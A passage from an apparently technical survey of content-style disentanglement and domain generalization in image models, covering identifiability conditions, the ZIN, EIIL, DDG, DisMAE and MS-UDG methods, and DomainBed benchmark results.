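| Kong and colleagues; Xie and colleagues | All factors independent within each domain | 2*d* + 1 for *d* variation factors | Content as a block, each variation factor separately |
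| Shrestha and Fu | Content block independent of variation block | As few as two | Both as blocks |
| Timilsina and colleagues | Orthogonal effects on the data, no statistical independence | Two or more | Both as blocks |

*Multi-domain Image Generation and Translation with Identifiability Guarantees* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2023) uses essentially the same conditions as Kong and colleagues. These conditions require 2*d* + 1 domains for *d* variation factors. The proof uses the first and second derivatives of each factor's log density, which gives 2*d* numbers per domain. One domain serves as the baseline, and the differences between its numbers and those of 2*d* other domains must be linearly independent. Four variation factors therefore require nine domains, but Kong and colleagues used four variation coordinates in experiments on PACS, which has only four domains: photographs, art, cartoons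 and sketches.

Shrestha and Fu (2024), in *Content-Style Learning from Unaligned Domains*, need fewer domains because they don't try to separate the variation factors from each other. They assume independence only between the two blocks, so the factors within a block may be related, and the theorem applies to more kinds of data. Independence between the blocks doesn't exclude the rotation, because *ĉ* is independent of *s* there too; only the domain variability assumption does.

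### Orthogonal effects on the image

Timilsina, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence*, drop statistical independence because variation often depends on content. The lighting in a scene, for example, depends on the objects in it. They consider how small changes in the factors affect the pixels. Let *J*_c be the table of pixel changes for the content factors and *J*_s the table for the variation factors. The condition is

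*J*_cᵀ *J*_s = 0

so any small change of content is orthogonal to any small change of variation.

The condition holds for some pairs of factors and fails for others. In an image of a blurred bright spot on a dark background, moving the spot to the right brightens one side and darkens the other, while raising its brightness affects both sides equally. Position and brightness are therefore orthogonal, because the products of the two changes cancel. Size and brightness are not orthogonal, because enlarging the spot brightens its surroundings, where raising the brightness also adds some light.

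Orthogonality can detect the rotation from the animal example. In the faulty decoder, a small change in *s* changes the animal's appearance and also turns the content. If *s* is a single number, the chain rule gives

*Ĵ*_s = *J*_s − θ′(*s*) *J*_c *Kc*

where *K* is a 90-degree turn and θ′ is the rate at which the angle changes. The content effects are *Ĵ*_c = *J*_c*R*(−θ). Since *J*_cᵀ*J*_s is zero for the true factors,

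*Ĵ*_cᵀ *Ĵ*_s = −θ′(*s*) *R*(−θ)ᵀ *J*_cᵀ*J*_c *Kc*

If the two content factors affect the image in different ways, *J*_cᵀ*J*_c is invertible. The expression can then be zero for all contents only if θ′(*s*) = 0. The angle must therefore be constant wherever *s* can vary continuously, and a constant rotation only mixes the content factors with each other.

But this argument doesn't work across a gap in *s*. If cats and dogs have separate ranges of *s*, the angle can be 0 degrees for all cats and 90 degrees for all dogs. The angle is constant within each range, so both decoders meet the orthogonality condition, and a cat looking right still becomes a dog looking down.

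Timilsina and colleagues prove that content can be recovered using distribution matching and domain variability, as in earlier work. They use orthogonality only to show that the variation code contains no content. If orthogonality holds only approximately, content can still be recovered, but traces of it can leak into the variation code. More can leak when the departure from orthogonality is larger or when content affects the image more strongly.

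Extra information about content can expose the rotation more directly. *Diversified Flow Matching with Translation Identifiability* (2025) requires one translation map to match several groups at once, and two groups can be enough. If animals are labelled as looking left or right, a 90-degree rotation would make them look up or down, so the groups would no longer match. The groups have to be chosen well, because these labels wouldn't reveal a model that swaps up and down. *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment* reports that one known pair can determine the map. In the animal example with one angle per species, a cat and a dog known to share a pose would fix the angle, unless both were looking straight ahead.

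### When the variation code is too large

These theorems usually assume that the researcher knows how many numbers are needed to represent content and variation, but nobody knows this for photographs. A code that is too small can't hold all the information. Shrestha and Fu show that a variation code that is too large is also a problem, because it may hold the whole image, including the content. The content code can then be constant and still satisfy both conditions of their method, because a constant has the same distribution in every domain and is independent of everything.

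Their remedy is to make the variation code sparse. Among all the codes that meet the two conditions, they choose the one with the fewest nonzero entries in its variation block:

minimise E‖*ŝ*‖₀

where ‖*ŝ*‖₀ is the number of nonzero entries. If the true variation needs 5 numbers and the content needs 3, a 20-number variation code could store both, but it would use at least 8 entries. The minimum of 5 leaves no room for content, which has to go into the content code. They prove that this recovers both blocks if the researcher's guesses for the two sizes are at least as large as the true sizes, although the proof also relies on domain variability.

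Counting nonzero entries is impractical during training, so the researchers penalised the sum of the absolute values instead. For animal and human faces, they used 384 numbers for content and 128 for variation. Kong and colleagues' conditions would require 257 domains for 128 variation factors, but the animal dataset has three. Without the sparsity penalty, different content codes produced almost the same pose, as one would expect if the variation code had encoded the content.

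### Results on animals and faces

Shrestha and Fu tested their method on AFHQ, which contains faces of cats, dogs and wild animals, and on two sets of celebrity faces. They compared it with the GAN of Xie and colleagues. To measure variety, they kept the content code fixed, drew different variation codes and computed the average visible difference between the images.

| Dataset | Domains | Variety, Xie and colleagues | Variety, Shrestha and Fu |
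|---|---|---|---|
| AFHQ | 3 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| CelebA-HQ | 2 | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| CelebA | 7 | 0.07 | 0.26 |

The older model repeatedly drew nearly the same kind of cat, while the new one drew different kinds in the same pose. Image quality was about equal. On AFHQ, the older model had a Fréchet inception distance (FID) of 6.28 and the new one had 6.19. FID compares the statistics of generated and real images, and a lower value means a closer match.

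If the variation code also changed the pose, the images would differ more and the variety score could rise, so a high score doesn't prove separation. The evidence that pose stays fixed comes from example pictures, not from a measurement of pose.

Timilsina and colleagues used a similar GAN but allowed content and variation to be dependent by giving them part of the same random input. They added the penalty

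‖*Ĵ*_sᵀ *Ĵ*_c‖² / (‖*Ĵ*_c‖² ‖*Ĵ*_s‖² + ε)

The denominator stops the model from lowering the penalty just by making both effects small, and the small constant ε prevents division by zero. Computing every pixel's response would take too long for large images, so the program estimates the penalty using a few random combinations of pixels.

The first test used handwritten digits in two domains. The digit's colour varied in one domain and the background colour in the other, and both colours depended on the digit. The model with the penalty kept the colours fixed when the digit changed. The same model without the penalty did not do so consistently, and neither did the GAN of Shrestha and Fu.

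The next table shows their results for translating animals between species and human faces between male and female. Each translation combines the content of one image with the variation of another. StarGANv2 is a system built specifically for translation.

| Method | Animals: FID | Animals: variety | Human faces: FID | Human faces: variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarGANv2 | 15.0 | 0.358 | 14.3 | 0.315 |
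| Xie and colleagues | 17.6 | 0.370 | 19.7 | 0.200 |
| Shrestha and Fu | 10.5 | 0.411 | 24.6 | 0.283 |
| Timilsina and colleagues | 7.1 | 0.439 | 12.9 | 0.311 |

The new method had the best image quality on both datasets and the most variety on animals. On human faces, its variety was about the same as StarGANv2's.

The pictures show more directly what the penalty does. With a fixed variation code and several poses, the model of Shrestha and Fu generated a lion, a wolf and a leopard. The new model generated a tiger and a leopard without the penalty, and the same fox each time with it. When translating cats into dogs, the model of Xie and colleagues tended to keep the shape of the cat's ears. These are selected examples, but unlike the variety score, they test whether the variation code keeps its meaning when the content changes.

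### When content is more common in one domain

Distribution matching assumes that each kind of content is equally common in every domain. Suppose half the patients at hospital A have a disease, compared with a tenth at hospital B. If the content code has the same distribution at both hospitals, any classifier that uses only this code will diagnose the disease in the same share of patients, *q*. Its error rate is then at least |0.5 − *q*| at A and at least |0.1 − *q*| at B. These bounds add up to at least 0.4, so the average error rate of the two hospitals is at least 20%, even with unlimited data. A code that kept the disease information would fail the matching test because its distribution would differ between the hospitals.

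Translation between domains has a similar problem. If most cats in a dataset face the camera and most dogs look to the side, a method that matches the distribution of poses has to change the pose of some cats when it translates them into dogs.

Kong and colleagues explicitly assume that label frequencies are the same in all domains. Li, Cai and colleagues (2023) say that this requirement, like the need for a large number of domains, is hard to meet in real applications. They propose a theory of subspace identification that relaxes these requirements.

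Another solution, used in *Should Bias be Eliminated?* (2025), is to match distributions separately for each combination of domain and class. Content then needs to have the same distribution across domains only within each class. In the hospital example, the method would compare patients with the disease at A and B, and separately compare patients without it, so the difference between 50% and 10% would no longer matter.

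Matching distributions within each class requires class labels in every matched domain, and a new hospital may not have any diagnoses yet. The mix of cases within a class can also differ between domains. If hospital B sees most of its patients at a late stage of the disease, matching would treat the stage as a difference between hospitals, although a doctor would count it as content.

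## Can the separation be learned when shifts are unlabelled?

Datasets often keep their class labels but lose their domain labels. For example, several hospitals may pool their scans and, for privacy, record each diagnosis but not which hospital the scan came from. The pooled scans still contain the differences between hospitals, but Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN* that the data and class labels alone are not enough, in general, to find them.

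### Two explanations for the same data

Their example has a label that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and two features that each match the label some of the time. In Colored MNIST, these features are the digit's shape and its colour. The pooled training data look like this:

| Shape matches label | Colour matches label | Share of images |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 63.75% |
| Yes | No | 11.25% |
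| No | Yes | 21.25% |
| No | No | 3.75% |

Overall, shape matches the label in 75% of images and colour in 85%. Suppose the images came from two equally large environments (another word for domains). At least two explanations fit:

| Explanation | Shape matches, environments 1 and 2 | Colour matches, environments 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shape is stable | 75% and 75% | 80% and 90% |
| Colour is stable | 80% and 70% | 85% and 85% |

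Within each environment, whether the shape matches is independent of whether the colour does. Both features therefore match in 0.75 × 0.85 = 63.75% of the pooled images under either explanation, and the other rows of the first table are also the same under both. More images would only make these percentages more precise. Yet a classifier for a new environment should rely on whichever feature is stable. Environment labels would reveal which one that is, because one could count each feature's matches in each environment and see which share stays the same.

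The theorem shows that, for any pooled distribution of this kind, a different process could have produced the same distribution with different stable features. Locatello and colleagues proved a similar result for unlabelled data, but this one holds even when the data has class labels.

Lin and colleagues tested the example with two sets of coloured digits, one for each explanation. In the test images, the unstable feature matched the label only 10% of the time. They compared ordinary training with invariant risk minimization (IRM), which searches for features on which the same classifier works best in every environment. They also tried EIIL, which infers the environments (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2021, *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*).

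| Method | Has environment labels | Test accuracy, shape stable | Test accuracy, colour stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |

Only IRM did well on both sets. A researcher who tested EIIL only on the standard Colored MNIST, where shape is stable, would conclude that it solved the problem.

### What extra information restores the answer

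The missing information doesn't have to be an environment label. Lin and colleagues use an auxiliary variable *Z*, such as the date or place of a photograph. Their method, ZIN, learns a function ρ that sorts the data into *K* environments using *Z* alone. The features Φ and a shared classifier ω then minimise

*R*(ω, Φ) + λ Σₖ [*R*ₖ(ω, Φ) − *R*ₖ(ωₖ, Φ)]

while ρ and the separate classifiers ωₖ maximise it. *R* is the average loss, *R*ₖ is the part of it that comes from environment *k*, and ωₖ is a classifier trained for that environment only. The bracket is zero if no environment would benefit from its own classifier. Because ρ maximises the penalty, the method searches for the division that makes unstable features look worst.

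The coloured digits show how small this penalty can be. Suppose that shape is stable and that *Z* identifies the true environments. Given the shape, the uncertainty about the label is 0.811 bits in both environments, so the penalty for shape is zero. Given the colour, the uncertainty is 0.610 bits in the pooled data and averages 0.595 bits when each environment has its own classifier, so the penalty for colour is only about 0.014 bits. But colour predicts the label better than shape by 0.201 bits in the pooled data. If the method could use only one of the two features, λ would have to exceed about 14 for it to choose shape.

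*Z* has to meet two conditions. Once the stable features *X*ᵥ are known, no division based on *Z* may reveal anything more about the label:

*H*(*Y* | *X*ᵥ, ρ(*Z*)) = *H*(*Y* | *X*ᵥ) for every ρ

Also, for each unstable feature *X*ₖ, some division must expose it by improving the prediction:

*H*(*Y* | *X*ₖ) − *H*(*Y* | *X*ₖ, ρ(*Z*)) ≥ *C* > 0 for some ρ

*H* is the uncertainty that remains about the label *Y*. Lin and colleagues prove that, under some further assumptions, ZIN finds the stable features if both conditions hold and fails otherwise. The proofs cover selecting features from a list and some linear combinations of features, but not a deep network that has to extract the features from pixels.

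The label can't serve as *Z*. If all the ones went into one environment and all the zeros into another, the environment would reveal the label and every feature would look unstable. Assigning each image to an environment individually causes the same problem, because the assignments can match the labels.

In practice, someone has to know enough about the data to choose *Z*. Lin and colleagues trained models to recognise smiling in CelebA photographs in which smiling was linked to gender. They gave ZIN other attributes, such as "young" and "eyeglasses", but not gender. In the hardest test setting, ZIN's accuracy rose from 47.6% with one attribute, the same as ordinary training, to 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven. IRM, which used gender labels, reached 75.0%.

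ZIN helps less when *Z* is poorly chosen. In another test, models trained on satellite data from outside Africa classified land cover in Africa. ZIN reached 66.1% with location as *Z* and 62.5% with climate, while ordinary training reached 58.3%. Lin and colleagues explain that climate helps to predict land cover directly, which breaks the first condition.

### Guessing environments from a model's mistakes

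EIIL uses no auxiliary variable. It starts from a fixed reference model, usually one trained in the ordinary way, and divides the training images into two environments so that the relation between the model's output and the true label differs as much as possible between them. It then trains a new model from scratch with IRM or a similar method, using these environments as if someone had labelled them.

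Creager and colleagues prove that if the reference model relies only on colour, the most extreme division puts the images whose colour matches the label in one environment and the rest in the other. Colour then always matches the label in the first environment and never in the second, so the new model learns to ignore it. Shape matches the label 75% of the time in both, so the model relies on shape instead.

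This also explains why EIIL failed when colour was stable. The two sets of digits have the same pooled distribution, and colour predicts the label better than shape in both, so ordinary training produces the same reference model and EIIL rejects colour both times. That is correct for one set, but for the other it leaves a classifier that relies on shape, which matches the label in only 10% of the test images.

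Creager and colleagues found the same dependence when they varied the share of wrong labels in Colored MNIST. When more than 20% of the labels were wrong, colour predicted the label better than shape did, the reference model relied on colour, and EIIL did at least as well as IRM with the original environment labels. When fewer than 10% were wrong, shape was the better predictor, and ordinary training worked well but EIIL failed. EIIL worked at every noise level when they replaced the reference model with a hand-written rule based on colour, but writing this rule requires knowing which feature is unstable.

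EIIL can help even when the reference model is only partly wrong. In Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water, most waterbirds in the training images appear on water. An ordinarily trained model classified 97.3% of test images correctly, but only 60.3% in the hardest group, waterbirds on land, which had 56 training examples. EIIL raised accuracy in that group to 78.7%, compared with 84.6% for a method that knew the groups. EIIL worked better here when the reference model's training was stopped early, perhaps because networks learn easy cues such as background colour first.

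### How DDG works

DDG, the method of Zhang and colleagues, needs class labels but no domain labels, and it works without recovering the environments. It treats differences within a domain, such as stroke thickness, the same way as differences between domains, such as angle. A semantic encoder turns an image *x* into a content code *ĉ*(*x*), and a variation encoder turns it into a variation code *ŝ*(*x*). The decoder *g* combines a content code and a variation code into an image. The classifier uses only the content code.

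The method assumes that replacing an image's variation code with that of any other image *x̃* leaves the class probabilities unchanged:

*p*(*y* | *x*) = *p*(*y* | *g*(*ĉ*(*x*), *ŝ*(*x̃*)))

For the digits, this means that a seven is still a seven when the decoder draws it with another digit's slant. To enforce invariance, DDG minimises the classification loss subject to a constraint on almost every pair of training images:

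‖*x* − *g*(*ĉ*(*x*), *ŝ*(*x̃*))‖₁ ≤ γ

The distance is the sum of absolute pixel differences, and the researcher chooses the margin γ. The decoder must rebuild *x* to within γ from the content code of *x* and the variation code of another image.

A neural network can't satisfy such a constraint exactly for every pair, so training turns it into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ. For a pair of images *i* and *j*, the loss is

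*L* = ℓ(*ĉ*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ) + λ max(‖*x*ᵢ − *g*(*ĉ*(*x*ᵢ), *ŝ*(*x*ⱼ))‖₁ − γ, 0)

where ℓ is the classification loss. Each round has two steps:

1. The program holds λ fixed and adjusts the encoders and the decoder to reduce *L*.
2. It holds the networks fixed and raises λ in proportion to the average amount by which the reconstructions exceed the margin.

The penalty weight λ grows as long as any reconstructions are outside the margin and stops growing once they are all inside. In theory λ can also fall, but in the published algorithm it cannot, because the algorithm counts only the excess over the margin, which is never negative. Unlike a fixed weight, this method doesn't require anyone to choose the balance between classification and reconstruction by hand.

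An optional third ingredient is to label the generated image *g*(*ĉ*(*x*ᵢ), *ŝ*(*x*ⱼ)) with the class of *x*ᵢ and train the classifier on it as well. If the two codes hold content and variation as intended, this gives the classifier examples of sevens at angles and in handwriting styles missing from the data.

Zhang and colleagues also bound the gap between the result of this procedure, trained on *n* images, and the best solution of the original constrained problem. The gap is at most

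(1 + |λ|)*m* + *O*(√(log *n* / *n*))

where *m* is smaller when the networks can closely imitate the ideal encoders and decoder. Larger networks and more data therefore bring training closer to solving the stated problem. The bound doesn't address whether a solution to that problem separates content from variation.

### What the constraint rewards

Setting the margin to zero makes the effect of the constraint clear. The requirement becomes

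*x* = *g*(*ĉ*(*x*), *ŝ*(*x̃*)) for almost every pair

If the variation code always comes from a single fixed image *x̃*₀, the decoder has to rebuild every image in the dataset from *ĉ*(*x*) and one constant, so *ĉ*(*x*) must contain the whole image, including its angle, thickness and colour. Replacing the variation code then has no effect on the output, so a model that has separated nothing satisfies the constraint perfectly.

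A model that separated the factors correctly would violate the constraint. Let *x* be an upright seven and *x̃* a digit tilted by 60 degrees. Combining the content of *x* with the variation of *x̃* should give a tilted seven, but the constraint requires the upright one.

A positive margin gives the content code room to leave something out. Suppose two images *x* and *x*′ have the same content code. With any third image's variation code, the decoder produces the same output for both, and this output must be within γ of each. By the triangle inequality,

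‖*x* − *x*′‖₁ ≤ 2γ

Any two images that differ by more than 2γ must have different content codes, even if they show the same digit at two angles. The margin must therefore be large enough to cover the changes the researcher wants the content code to ignore.

Pixel distance doesn't distinguish a change of variation from a change of content. Suppose ink covers an eighth of each digit image, and distance is the average difference per pixel, from 0 for white to 1 for black. Two 7s at different angles whose strokes overlap by half differ by 0.125. A 3 and an 8 at the same angle may overlap more than that and so differ by less. If so, any margin that lets the decoder tilt the 7 would also let it turn the 3 into the 8. At a margin of 0.25, the decoder could return any digit, because even two digits with no ink in common differ by only 0.25.

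Zhang, Wang and colleagues later retrained DDG. Their paper, *Disentangling Masked Autoencoders for Unsupervised Domain Generalization* (2024), lists 0.25 as DDG's default margin. How strict this margin is for photographs depends on how the program scales the pixels.

The classification loss keeps class information in the content code, which the margin alone doesn't guarantee, but it doesn't remove other information. If colour predicts the label in the training data, the loss even favours keeping colour in the content code. The theorem of Lin and colleagues also applies to DDG, because DDG is trained only on images and class labels. It would therefore learn the same model from the two sets of coloured digits, although their stable features differ.

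To get sharper pictures, Zhang and colleagues add an adversarial term, in which a discriminator compares the recombined images with real ones. They also add a cycle term, for which the program swaps the variation codes of *x* and *x̃*, encodes the two new images, swaps the variation codes back and compares the result with the originals. A correct model passes this test because the second swap undoes the first. A model whose decoder ignores the variation code also passes, since neither swap changes the images it produces, and those images look real because they are copies of real ones.

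None of these terms rules out a content code that holds everything. If swapping codes in DDG still produces real changes, the network design probably helps. In the version Zhang and colleagues used for pictures and generated data, the variation code passes through the decoder's main layers, while the content code only adjusts the scale and offset of those layers' signals. This makes it hard for the decoder to generate an image without using the variation code.

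### Accuracy on four benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues tested DDG on four collections, each time training on all domains but one and testing on the one left out. Besides PACS and the rotated digits, they used VLCS, which combines photographs of five classes from four older datasets, and Camelyon17. Camelyon17 contains tissue images from five medical centres, and the task is to detect tumours in them. The table shows average accuracy over the left-out domains.

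| Benchmark | Ordinary training | DDG | DDG with generated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 87.2% | 88.9% | 89.3% |
| VLCS | 77.8% | 80.0% | 80.7% |
| Rotated digits | 98.1% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| Camelyon17 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.9% |

DDG did better than ordinary training on all four, by between 0.3 and 2.2 percentage points, and generated data added at most another 0.7. On PACS, accuracy rose most for sketches, from 80.4% to 84.3%, and fell slightly for photographs. On the rotated digits, the gains were at the two ends of the range, such as a rise from 96.8% to 97.4% at 75 degrees.

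Methods that use domain labels did not generally do better. The best version of MBDG, which uses domain labels and a separately trained image translator, reached 87.3% on PACS. On VLCS, however, CDANN, which matches features across labelled domains, scored 80.2%, slightly more than DDG without generated data.

The evidence for these differences is thin. Zhang and colleagues ran the experiment with only two random seeds, and the standard error for DDG on the cartoons in PACS was 1.9 points, close to the 2.2-point gain there. They also chose each method's settings by its accuracy on held-out images from the test domain. Every method had this advantage, so the comparison isn't obviously unfair, but a developer whose model has to work in a new hospital has no labelled images from that hospital for choosing settings.

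Zhang, Wang and colleagues chose the settings using only the training domains, ran three seeds and replaced the original network with a vision transformer. DDG scored higher than ordinary training on PACS (84.7% compared with 83.6%) but lower than ordinary training on VLCS (77.4% compared with 78.8%). Since both the network and the selection rule had changed, it is unclear which change removed DDG's advantage on VLCS.

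The reason for DDG's gains is uncertain too. As evidence of invariance, Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier to tell features of the training domains from features of the test domain. If σ is its error rate, the distance between the domains is

*d* = 2(1 − 2σ)

which is zero when the classifier can only guess. The distance was smaller for DDG than for ordinary training or IRM, so its features revealed less about the domain. But a model can have such features without having a variation code that controls anything, and rebuilding images may simply be a useful extra task for the network.

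### The swapped images and two open problems

The generated images are more direct evidence of control. By swapping codes between PACS images, Zhang and colleagues could change a dog's colour without changing the colour of its nose and eyes. On rotated digits, swapping the variation code transferred both the angle, which differs between domains, and the stroke thickness, which differs within them. Interpolating between two variation codes changed the images gradually, which suggests that the decoder had not just memorised its training images.

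These are selected examples, and the researchers didn't measure how often a swap preserved the class or changed only what it should. The pictures also come from models trained with the adversarial term, while most of the accuracy experiments used a plain autoencoder, so they don't show whether the model that scored 88.9% on PACS could make such swaps.

Zhang and colleagues leave two problems open: separating the variation factors from each other with limited supervision, and measuring in a controlled way how generated data affect the classifier. DDG can transfer a digit's angle and thickness together, but it cannot control the angle alone. Without a control for each factor, all the variation changes at once in every generated image, so nobody can tell whether the rise from 88.9% to 89.3% came from new colours, new backgrounds or new poses.

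### Removing the class labels

DDG relies on class labels to keep content in the content code. Zhang, Wang and colleagues dropped class labels in DisMAE but kept domain labels, which identify the shifts.

DisMAE builds on the masked autoencoder (MAE), which hides most of an image and learns to fill in the missing patches. It adds a small variation encoder beside the main semantic encoder. The decoder receives the semantic encoder's detailed output but only a single summary vector from the variation encoder, which limits how much content the variation code can carry. Unlike in DDG, the decoder rebuilds an image *x*ᵢ from that image's own semantic and variation codes.

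The method also compares this reconstruction, *x*′ᵢᵢ, with reconstructions *x*′ᵢⱼ that use the variation codes of other images *j* from the same domain:

*l* = −log [exp(sim(*x*ᵢ, *x*′ᵢᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(*x*ᵢ, *x*′ᵢⱼ)/τ)]

Here sim measures how similar two images are, τ is a constant, and the sum includes *j* = *i*. The loss is small when the image's own variation code gives a much better reconstruction than any other. DDG penalises a recombined image for being far from the original, whereas DisMAE penalises it for being close. This prevents the decoder from ignoring the variation code, which DDG's constraint allows. If the decoder ignored the code, all the reconstructions would be the same, and with 96 images to compare, the loss would stay at ln 96, about 4.6.

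DisMAE tries to keep domain information out of the content code by using a classifier that predicts the domain from it. Each image's loss is divided by the probability the classifier assigns to the true domain. An image whose domain is obvious (probability 0.9) gets a weight of about 1.1, and one whose domain the classifier can only guess among three gets a weight of 3. The classifier's predictions for sketches drifted towards one in three, the level of guessing, during training with these weights, but not during training without them.

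Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained DisMAE without class labels on paintings, photographs and sketches from 20 classes of DomainNet, a large image collection. They then used class labels to train a classifier and tested it on clip art, infographics and quick drawings. With 1% of the labels, average accuracy was 15.2%, compared with 13.7% for a plain MAE. With all the labels, it was 44.9%, compared with 38.8%.

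In a smaller version of the experiment, the plain MAE averaged 35.9%. Adding the comparison of reconstructions raised the average to 38.7%, and adding the weights raised it to 39.4%. When the comparison used images from different domains instead of the same one, the average was only 37.0%. Most of the gain therefore came from comparing images within a domain, which forces the variation code to record more than the domain's general style.

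Adding a classification loss let DisMAE use class labels as well. It then scored 86.4% on PACS and 80.4% on VLCS, higher than DDG in the same tests. DisMAE is limited as a generator. Swaps could turn the background of a flower blue without changing the flower, but the model handled fine lines and details poorly. Its variation code mostly captured broad areas of colour and background.

### Removing both kinds of label

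Pan, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal Semantic Sufficiency Meets Unsupervised Domain Generalization*, go further with MS-UDG, which learns its codes without class or domain labels. MS-UDG pairs each image *x*₁ with an altered copy *x*₂, made by breaking *x*₁ into waves of different frequencies and mixing their strengths with those of another random image. This changes colours and textures much more than outlines.

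A contrastive loss then trains an encoder to give the two versions of an image similar codes and different images different codes. The resulting code *z* should hold what the versions share, which includes the content and possibly some style that survived the alteration. Two small networks therefore divide *z* into a content code *ĉ* and a variation code *ŝ*.

Let *C* be the true content. The unwanted information in the content code is *I*(*ĉ*; *x* | *C*), or what the code reveals about the image beyond its content. Pan and colleagues show that, under their assumptions,

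*I*(*ĉ*; *x* | *C*) = *I*(*ĉ*; *ŝ*) + *I*(*z*; *x* | *C*) − *I*(*ŝ*; *x* | *C*)

The middle term is fixed once *z* is, which leaves two objectives. The first is to minimise the information that the two codes share, *I*(*ĉ*; *ŝ*), and the second is to maximise the information that the variation code holds about the image beyond its content, *I*(*ŝ*; *x* | *C*). Suppose *z* holds 5 bits of unwanted information, the variation code holds 4 of them, and the two codes share 1 bit. The content code then holds 5 − 4 + 1 = 2 unwanted bits. It would hold none if the variation code held all 5 and the codes shared nothing.

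Neither quantity can be computed directly, so the method uses substitutes. For the shared information, a second contrastive loss pulls the content codes of the two versions together and pushes them away from the variation codes. For the variation code, the decoder has to rebuild each version from the other version's content code:

½(‖*g*(*ĉ*₁, *ŝ*₂) − *x*₂‖² + ‖*g*(*ĉ*₂, *ŝ*₁) − *x*₁‖²)

This resembles DDG's constraint, except that the target is the image that supplied the variation code. The two versions have the same content, so the correct output of a swap is known, and the decoder can't produce it without using the variation code.

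The opposite failure, a variation code that holds the whole image, is still possible. The second contrastive loss is supposed to prevent this, but it compares the codes through their dot product, which can miss shared information. For example, if *ĉ* = (*a*, 0) and *ŝ* = (0, *a*), the dot product is zero even though both codes contain *a*. This overlap would do little harm to a classifier that uses only *ĉ*, but swapping variation codes would also transfer content.

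Pan and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why removing unwanted information should help. The lowest achievable error on a later task *T* is at most

1 − exp(−(*H*(*T*) + *I*(*ĉ*; *x* | *C*)))

so the bound falls as the unwanted information does. But if the task is to tell apart seven equally common classes, as PACS nearly is, *H*(*T*) is ln 7. Even with no unwanted information, the bound is then 6/7, or 86%, which is the error rate of random guessing. The case for the method therefore has to rest on its results.

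The next table shows average accuracy on PACS after training a classifier with different shares of the class labels. All the networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet.

| Share of labels used | First contrastive loss only | MS-UDG | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 42.5% | 45.3% | 44.9% |
| 5% | 56.2% | 63.0% | 56.4% |
| 10% | 64.8% | 68.4% | 62.9% |
| 100% | not reported | 72.9% | 71.4% |

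The two objectives worked best together. With 5% of the labels, adding the objective that limits shared information raised accuracy by 1.7 points and adding the reconstruction objective raised it by 1.6, but adding both raised it by 6.9. These figures are averages, and results varied widely between domains. With 1% of the labels, MS-UDG recognised 42.7% of the photographs, while an earlier method, BrAD, recognised 61.8%.

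MS-UDG doesn't contradict the theorem of Lin and colleagues, because its altered copies bring in outside information. By mixing wave strengths, the researchers decided in advance that colours and textures are variation and outlines are content. That suits PACS, where a drawn dog and a photographed dog belong to the same class. For coloured digits whose colour is the stable feature, the same mixing would teach the model to discard colour, the feature it should keep. Lyou (2026), in *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck*, also puts the emphasis on supervision that enforces invariance, not on better representations.

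According to *DomCLP* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2025), the kind of loss used in the first contrastive step can suppress features that all domains share and amplify features specific to a domain. This is probably because images are easier to tell apart when they differ in style. MS-UDG's copies counteract this by changing the style within each pair, but dividing *z* afterwards can't recover any content the first step loses.

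Pan and colleagues designed MS-UDG for domains that differ strongly, such as photographs and sketches, and they expect less benefit when the shift is subtle. Two hospitals with slightly different scanners may be such a case. The difference between their scans could be much smaller than the change the program makes to each copy, and it may involve different properties of the image.

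## Does the separation make classifiers more robust?

DDG's gains over ordinary training were small, and its gain on VLCS disappeared in a later retest. Larger comparisons give a better idea of whether separating content from variation helps a classifier in new domains. The separation could help in two ways.

One is to predict from the content code alone. If the code *ĉ* holds no variation, and content relates to the label in the same way everywhere, then

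*p*_test(*y* | *ĉ*) = *p*_train(*y* | *ĉ*)

and a new angle or background can't change the prediction. This protection can cost accuracy on familiar data, as in the first two domains of Colored MNIST, where colour predicts the label better than shape does.

A classifier can also be trained on generated data. In DDG's optional step, the decoder produces a version of a training image with new variation, and this version keeps the original label. This weakens a misleading link between variation and label if the new variation is chosen independently of the label.

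Suppose 95% of the sevens in the training data lean and 95% of the ones stand upright. If the program makes half of the generated images of each digit lean, leaning gives no information about the label in those images. In a training set that is half original and half generated, 72.5% of sevens and 27.5% of ones lean, so the misleading link is weaker but still there. The generated images also have to be correct, and generators often draw rare combinations, such as upright sevens, badly.

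### DomainBed

Papers on domain generalization used different networks, datasets and ways of choosing settings, which made their results hard to compare. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed to test methods under the same conditions. The 2021 version covers 14 methods and seven datasets, including PACS, VLCS and the rotated and coloured digits. They tried 20 random settings for each method and left-out domain and repeated the whole study three times, training 58,000 networks in total.

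They chose among the settings in three ways: by accuracy on held-out images from the training domains, by leaving out one training domain at a time, and by accuracy on images from the test domain, which a developer wouldn't normally have. The table shows average accuracy over the seven datasets for some of the methods. CORAL matches the mean and covariance of features across domains, DANN trains features that a second network can't use to identify the domain, and SagNet tries to make a network ignore style.

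| Method | Chosen on training domains | Chosen by leaving one domain out | Chosen on test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.6% | 63.2% | 68.7% |
| CORAL | 67.5% | 65.0% | 69.2% |
| SagNet | 67.2% | 63.6% | 68.7% |
| DANN | 66.1% | 63.4% | 67.7% |
| IRM | 65.4% | 62.0% | 66.9% |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that no method beats ordinary training by more than one point. CORAL is an exception in their own results, beating it by 1.8 points in the middle column, but they found none of the improvements statistically significant.

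How settings are chosen can matter more than the training method. On Colored MNIST, IRM averaged 52.0% accuracy when settings were chosen on the training domains, about the same as ordinary training at 51.5%. When settings were chosen on the test domain, IRM reached 67.7% and ordinary training 57.8%. Models that use colour score better on held-out images from the first two domains, so choosing settings on those images tends to discard the settings that would have worked in the third.

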